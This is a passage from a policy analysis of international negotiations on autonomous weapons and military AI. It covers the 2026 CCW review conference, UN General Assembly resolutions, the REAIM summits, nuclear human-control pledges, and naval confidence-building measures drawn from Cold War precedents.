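China has kept the most freedom of action. In September it said only that it supported the continued development of rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a weapon counted as unacceptable only if, among other conditions, it was impossible to stop once launched. Such a ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch, so China could accept the ban and give up almost nothing that its forces might want to use.

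Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and many others want a binding protocol. Austria argues that without common rules each government will interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine the law. Mexico said that the unresolved questions had become clear enough to negotiate, so another round of discussion would add little. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. Norway was more flexible. It wanted a binding agreement to be one aim of the negotiations but also saw a role for practical guidelines. It recalled that the talks behind the 2003 protocol had combined negotiation with meetings of specialists, so the American wish for more technical work need not delay negotiations.

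Britain, France and Germany stand between the two camps. At the September meeting none of them asked for binding rules:

- Britain wanted a new mandate that built on the report and could "command broad support".
- France said the mandate could be one for negotiations but offered to work towards whatever could win consensus.
- Germany wanted to deepen work on a "meaningful instrument".

France and Germany had gone further in 2025, when they were among the states behind a working paper that declared them ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (United Nations, 2025). But a state can be ready to negotiate without having decided that the result should be binding, so the number of supporters depends on whether such states are counted. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states halfway through the November conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous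 weapons*, describes them all as supporters, whereas Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Outside organisations pressed hardest for a treaty. The UN and the ICRC jointly called for binding rules in August (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). At the September meeting, the ICRC's delegate said that the group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument that would contain the agreed elements. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same and campaigns in particular for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

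### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference about every five years to decide on the convention's future work. The seventh opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on a binding protocol. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

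The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) describes the last day of the conference, which was due to end at 6 pm on Friday, November 20. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, and Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni as the deadline approached. One diplomat thought positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". The talks finished shortly before 5 am on Saturday.

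The wording changed considerably along the way:

| Text | What the expert group would do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the seven states | Negotiate a protocol within a year | Binding |
| Draft on Friday | "Progressively develop further rules and other possible measures" | Binding rules not considered for now |
| Final decision | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 | Decided after the drafting |

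The final decision is much weaker than the seven states' proposal. It is somewhat stronger than Friday's draft because it commits the group to drafting an instrument and leaves open whether it will be binding. This may be why a diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but added that it could have been much worse (The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)).

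The new mandate does not include the word "negotiate." Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist names both Russia and the United States as the obstacle. Russia would have kept its veto over the final text even if the word had been included, because a protocol also needs consensus. But it avoided a shared commitment to aim for a treaty, which would have made a later refusal more embarrassing. It also gained time, since the seven states had wanted to finish in half as long.

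Reactions depended on what people compared the result with. Thöni and the Swiss government called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be half full or half empty, since Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down".

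Brazil's conduct shows how the consensus rule shaped the bargain. Brazil was one of the seven, and in September it had rejected any simple extension of the old mandate. It could have vetoed the compromise. But on the Friday its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that leaving empty-handed would be terrible for the world and for the UN, and he said afterwards that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". A veto is of little use to a delegation that fears failure this much, and Russia was not restrained by that fear.

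The conference offers only limited support for the claim that rivalry weakens shared standards. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. Neither wants rules that would slow it down while the other continues, as the race models would predict. But both also have reasons that would apply without a rival, such as a general dislike of international limits on their forces. Neither has publicly offered to accept a treaty if the other does too, as it might if rivalry were the main obstacle, though this may be because the CCW has no inspectors who could check a rival's compliance.

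### What the General Assembly can do

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and decides by vote, so no state can block a resolution alone. It voted on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its resolutions to the full Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
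| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Two days of open consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW's elements |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the first and against the third. The change of president in January 2025 explains this switch better than rivalry does, as with the AI summits. In 2023, China abstained and India voted against.

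The number of votes in favour fell slightly as the requests became more demanding. The draft of the 2025 resolution published by the United Nations asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Still, 156 states voted for the resolution, almost four times the 42 that had said two months earlier that they were ready to negotiate. Voting for a resolution that asks others to finish their work commits a government to very little. The resolution also put the subject on the agenda for autumn 2026.

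The Assembly can do three things that the CCW's parties cannot. It can include the roughly 65 UN members that have not joined the convention. It can discuss matters outside humanitarian law, such as police use of these weapons, their spread to armed groups and the risk of war between states. And it can start negotiations or adopt a treaty text by majority vote.

In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly could do something similar for autonomous weapons in 2028 if the expert group finishes a text that only a few states reject. Campaigners would rather not wait. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund said that Friday's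 draft looked designed to keep talks trapped in a "dysfunctional consensus process".

A treaty adopted by vote still binds only the states that join it. Singapore, which says it shares the aspiration for binding rules, warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa supports negotiations but cautioned against moving them to another forum, because rival processes could deepen divisions.

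### What happened with landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice gone outside the CCW to write a stronger treaty without the main military powers. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after a CCW review conference in 2006 failed to agree to negotiate on them. This process produced a treaty in 2008.

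Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the ban also had some influence on countries that had not joined. In 2014 the United States decided to give up anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula, although later presidents reversed and then restored that policy. The cluster-munition treaty also affected business. Textron, then the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get sales approved.

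Both treaties have weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban because they fear Russia, which was never bound by it. Lithuania also left the cluster-munition treaty. A working paper for the 2026 review of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) says that the treaty has strengthened the global norm, but it acknowledges slower accessions, Lithuania's withdrawal, and the continued use, transfer and production of the weapons. These departures are good evidence for the competition claim because the states cited a threatening rival and had kept the mine ban for years while the threat seemed smaller.

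The 1996 protocol on mines shows what a weaker agreement can achieve when major military powers join it, as the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did. It requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for detectors to find them, which makes clearance safer. But it permits the use of these mines, and it did not stop Russia from mining Ukraine on an enormous scale.

States do not always have to choose between the two kinds of agreement, since many belong to both the mine ban and the protocol. But the order in which the agreements are made may matter. In 2011 the CCW's parties considered a weaker protocol that would have let the main powers keep their newer cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it, many because they feared it would make weapons they had already banned look legitimate. An early ban on autonomous weapons could similarly lead its members to oppose a later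 compromise with the United States and Russia.

Autonomous weapons would also be harder to ban than mines. Armies could tolerate the loss of mines, and inspectors can count the mines as a state destroys them. Many militaries expect autonomy to be central to future wars, and a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon. Mines had visibly maimed thousands of civilians before the ban, whereas most people have never knowingly seen the results of an autonomous attack.

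The better choice depends on what the agreement is for. A treaty to protect civilians does some good in each state that joins, because that state's forces stop using the weapon. A treaty to prevent escalation works mainly between rivals, and usually only if both belong. Suppose ten states have autonomous weapons and five of them join a treaty. The treaty binds half of the states, but it includes both members of only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22 per cent. It would cover an even smaller share of the dangerous pairs if the states outside were the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan, whose rivalries cause much of the worry about escalation.

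A modest text that those states accept could therefore do more to prevent escalation than a strong treaty without them, provided that it includes limits like those the ICRC recommends. The elements agreed in September do not clearly include such limits. A treaty without those states would have a better chance of protecting civilians, as the mine ban did for two decades, though its members might leave if a neighbour outside it began to threaten them.

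## Military AI agreements outside the weapons convention

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons mostly concern the protection of civilians. Governments address escalation more directly at a series of military AI summits, in an American-led declaration, at the UN General Assembly and in statements by the nuclear powers. These have produced many promises since 2022 but no binding rules or inspections. Navies have done better with modest rules for avoiding collisions, which they could extend to uncrewed ships and aircraft.

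### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva talks largely do not address.

| Summit | Text | Main requests | States endorsing | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Keep people responsible; write national policies | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
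| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Suitable human involvement; human control of nuclear use | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Training, testing, audit trails, steps against escalation | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The counts for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. The later figure of 45, which includes Britain, France and Pakistan, comes from a list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

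REAIM (2026) is the most practical of the three texts. It recommends that militaries familiarise operators with a system before they use it, test each system for a defined purpose, and keep records that investigators can follow after an incident. It also suggests that states guard against "unintended escalation" by sharing their policies, holding joint table-top exercises, visiting each other's facilities and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These measures are all voluntary, and no one checks whether the states that endorsed the text carry them out.

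According to RSIS, the states left out three of the five main recommendations from an expert commission set up by the summits: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks the nuclear omission was predictable because nuclear powers reject conditions on their arsenals. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had endorsed a non-binding nuclear clause in Seoul.

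### Why the main powers stayed out

Several delegates in A Coruña said tension between the United States and Europe had made countries wary of signing joint texts (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. A UN researcher who had advised on the process said some states disliked the more concrete policies. These explanations fit the hesitant middle powers best, and ten of them signed later.

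The American refusal followed a change of policy in Washington. The United States' *Explanation of vote* from autumn 2025 says that the Trump administration will "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but it welcomes discussion of military AI outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, yet the United States declined to sign three months later, so it evidently objected to more than the venue. President Biden's government had faced the same Chinese competition and endorsed both earlier texts.

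China's reasons are less clear. It endorsed the most general text and neither of the later ones, much as it has favoured a ban in Geneva that would constrain it little. The nuclear clause was probably not why it declined to endorse the Seoul text, because Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle two months later.

Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists Russia and Israel among the states that refused to sign in 2026. The Dutch had not invited Russia to the first summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Israel attended the first summit but did not sign there either. Russia and Israel have both used AI in recent wars, which gives them a reason to avoid promises about testing and oversight, although Ukraine signed despite having the same reason.

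Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, want middle powers to continue without the United States and China. Such a group could prevent some accidents by sharing training and testing methods, but it could do much less about a crisis between the United States and China.

### The Political Declaration and American rules

On the last day of the Hague summit, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which it revised in November 2023. The declaration is more specific than the Call to Action. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes its request that states document their data and design methods well enough for their own defence personnel to audit them. The declaration also asks that militaries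 be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Internal audits can catch mistakes, but they don't give rival states anything to inspect.

Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the states that joined the declaration, but China and Russia did not. More than 50 countries sent representatives to a meeting near Washington in March 2024 to put its principles into practice. The Trump administration has since stepped back from such work, and Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the training "previously done" under the declaration. Governments can still follow the declaration, but it no longer has the US backing that gave it influence.

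The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for American forces. The 2023 version requires human judgement and a senior review, which the deputy defence secretary can waive when a military need is urgent. It also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. This limit can help prevent escalation. In Leys's scenario, it would have stopped the submarine from sinking a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire, provided that the commander had set a short enough time.

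China can read the directive but cannot see the time limit a commander has set on a particular weapon. The directive may also change. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to find and remove "bureaucratic barriers" to AI, according to Hiebert, and in June the White House ordered an update to the directive itself. A faster review need not be worse, but any loosening of the limits on time and area would matter more for escalation than most of the wording that diplomats argue over.

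### Seven pledges on nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ in scope.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022; reaffirmed May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
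| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy and joint paper, 2022 | Nuclear weapons at all times, including actions critical to informing decisions |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
| China | Joint affirmation with the US, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN; Blueprint for Action | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
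| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 nuclear treaty review | Human judgement to play a "decisive role" in nuclear matters |

Israel and North Korea have made no such pledge.

The Chinese statement came from a meeting between Xi and Biden in Lima, where the two countries affirmed the principle together for the first time. The statement covers only the final decision. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader with six minutes to respond ordered a launch, the Lima wording would be satisfied because a human made the decision. The American, British and French wording is stricter because it also covers the information that reaches the leader, but no one has said how thoroughly a person must check the software's report.

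The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that leaders should at least know when an assessment came from AI, be able to question its assumptions and confidence, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Stanislav Petrov could do all of this in 1983. A government could rehearse the procedure in exercises and describe it to rivals, but the rivals would have to trust that its officers would follow it in a real alert. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the pledges, and it calls for independent audits and regular reports by military officials. Audits would help most, but nuclear command systems are among the last things a state would open to outsiders.

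The pledges also leave out much of what could cause a nuclear crisis. SIPRI describes a scenario in which one state uses AI in a cyberattack on another state's space system, which supports both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the other state responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Both governments could have kept their pledges up to that point. Another gap concerns Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A pledge about the decision to launch it does not cover whether anyone could call it back.

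### Two General Assembly resolutions

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the whole system of nuclear command and communications, including any part that uses AI. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urges nuclear states to publish policies that rule out machines starting a nuclear attack by themselves. These states may "voluntarily inform relevant forums" about how they carry this out, so the resolution does not require them to report.

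The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against it. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained. Four of the six opponents and all three abstainers have pledged human control, but the resolution goes further than their pledges. It covers entire command systems, and its first line calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could accept human control and still object to that statement.

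A second resolution, on military AI in general, called for a three-day exchange of views. The committee voted 166 to 5 in favor. The United States, which had voted for a similar text in 2024, opposed it along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

UN members discussed military AI in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), many participants warned that faster decisions would leave less time for judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, but participants largely agreed to keep talking. The discussion also raised escalation with nearly all UN members, which neither REAIM nor the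 weapons convention talks had done.

### How confidence-building measures would work

A confidence-building measure is meant to reduce the risk that a misunderstanding leads to war. It stops short of arms control because it does not limit either side's weapons.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and notification | Mistaking a patrol for an attack, or a crewed ship for a drone | Markings and announced routes |
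| Rules for encounters | An approach that looks hostile | Distance, speed and course |
| Hotline | An accident that looks deliberate | Whether someone answers |
| Keep-out zone | Flash war; threats to nuclear forces | Positions, except under water |
| Shared test practices | Malfunctions and misidentification | Methods, but seldom results |

Marking vessels as uncrewed relies on the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found in wargames. Officers who know that an approaching vessel has no crew can treat a collision as property damage, but they may also be tempted to attack or seize the vessel. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and returned it five days later. Marking therefore works better with an agreement that a drone is still its owner's property.

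Encounter rules define an ordinary approach for both sides. In March 2023 a Russian fighter harassing an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea hit the drone's propeller, and the American operators had to bring the drone down in the water. A rule against close passes would have made the Russian manoeuvre a clear violation. Programmers can also build such a rule into a drone, which may follow it more consistently than a human pilot would.

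A hotline helps after the first shot, when one government needs to tell the other that one of its drones malfunctioned and that it has grounded the rest. It is useless during an exchange that lasts half a minute, and it works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

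A buffer zone between forces can leave enough time to use a hotline. Suppose two fleets keep their attack drones 60 kilometres apart, and the drones fly at 50 metres a second. One side's drones would take 20 minutes to cross that distance, or 10 minutes to meet the other side's if both advanced. Missiles flying at 300 metres a second would cross it in 200 seconds, so a zone wide enough for drones may be far too narrow for other weapons. A zone around nuclear submarines or mobile launchers would also reassure their owner that nobody was preparing to destroy them. But to draw one around its submarines, a government would have to reveal roughly where they patrol, which few governments would be willing to do.

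Sharing test practices would have addressed faults like those in the Patriot system, whose software used very broad criteria to identify missiles. Two militaries could agree to test their air-defence software against airliners, friendly jets with broken transponders and false radar tracks, without having to reveal their results. Each would then know which kinds of mistakes the other had at least tested for.

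### The CNAS wargame on uncrewed ships and aircraft

Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at CNAS, developed possible rules for uncrewed systems and tested them in a wargame with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* described the wargame in 2024. The players faced a crisis in the South China Sea, set six years in the future. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers had deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The options ranged from an American statement of norms to extensive negotiations with China.

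Shugart also found gaps in the existing rules. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on board at all times. Others, including agreements between the United States and China, cover only ships and aircraft with crews.

The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart gave three reasons: American drones would probably follow them anyway, a public statement would pressure China, and at least one side's drones would be predictable. Accidents could still happen, but they would be less likely than if neither side followed the rules.

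In terms of the payoff table for AI developers, Shugart claims that a side is better off keeping the standard even when its rival lowers it, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. This is convincing for a rule requiring drones to stay clear of other ships, because a navy that follows it loses fewer drones. It is less convincing for a keep-out zone, which a rival could occupy as soon as the other side left. The game relied on expert judgement about one crisis and could not measure how many accidents the rules would prevent.

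### What Cold War rivals agreed

The best evidence that hostile militaries can cooperate on safety comes from the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their crews often sailed dangerously close to each other, aimed guns at each other and flew low over each other's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and crashed nearby, killing the bomber's crew.

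The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required commanders to keep clear of each other and to give advance notice of actions that might endanger shipping. It also banned simulated attacks on passing ships and set up signals for manoeuvring close together. It did not limit the number of ships or fix a minimum distance. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, mostly out of public view. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

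Nuclear safety is a second case. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, known as permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that the Soviet government would hear it. In 1971 the two countries agreed to keep improving their own safeguards and to notify each other of any accident that might lead to nuclear war. But when Chinese experts asked for American help with such locks in the 1990s, the United States declined, partly because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons.

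Several conditions made these arrangements possible. Both navies had crews at risk and had already had accidents, and a captain could see and photograph a violation. The naval rules did not limit either side's fighting power. The idea of a weapon lock was simple enough to explain without revealing a code or a design. Each government also wanted its own weapons locked regardless of what the other did.

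### Whether the same conditions hold for software

The United States and China operate ships, aircraft and drones close to each other in the western Pacific, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died after his jet collided with an American spy plane. The two militaries have held maritime safety talks since 1998. China suspended them in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution also hold an unofficial dialogue on military AI. Delegates discussed its practices at the 2026 summit, according to UNIDIR (2026).

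Geography is less favourable. The 1972 agreement covered the high seas, where neither side claimed sovereignty. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union considered its own. China claims most of the South China Sea, so it may regard an American drone there as an intruder even if it operates safely.

The larger difficulty is that software can change overnight. A Soviet captain could change his behaviour too, but he could not make every ship in the fleet do so within seconds, as an update could with drones. If a drone breaks no rule in 100 encounters, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a drone with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of such a record (0.97¹⁰⁰). After an update, the count has to start again. A drone may also have a wartime mode that no rival sees in peacetime.

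Rivals can agree most easily on conduct they can observe from outside, such as distance, speed, markings and the areas where drones operate. They cannot observe when a weapon will return fire or how much force it may use. Even if a state handed over the source code, inspectors could not be sure that the drone was running that code.

Safety ideas can spread without inspection when a state benefits from adopting them alone. A rule that a weapon must stop attacking after a set time without contact would protect its owner from an unwanted war, as locks on nuclear weapons did. A cap on the force used in return fire is harder to spread this way, because a commander who secretly raised the cap might win the first exchange.
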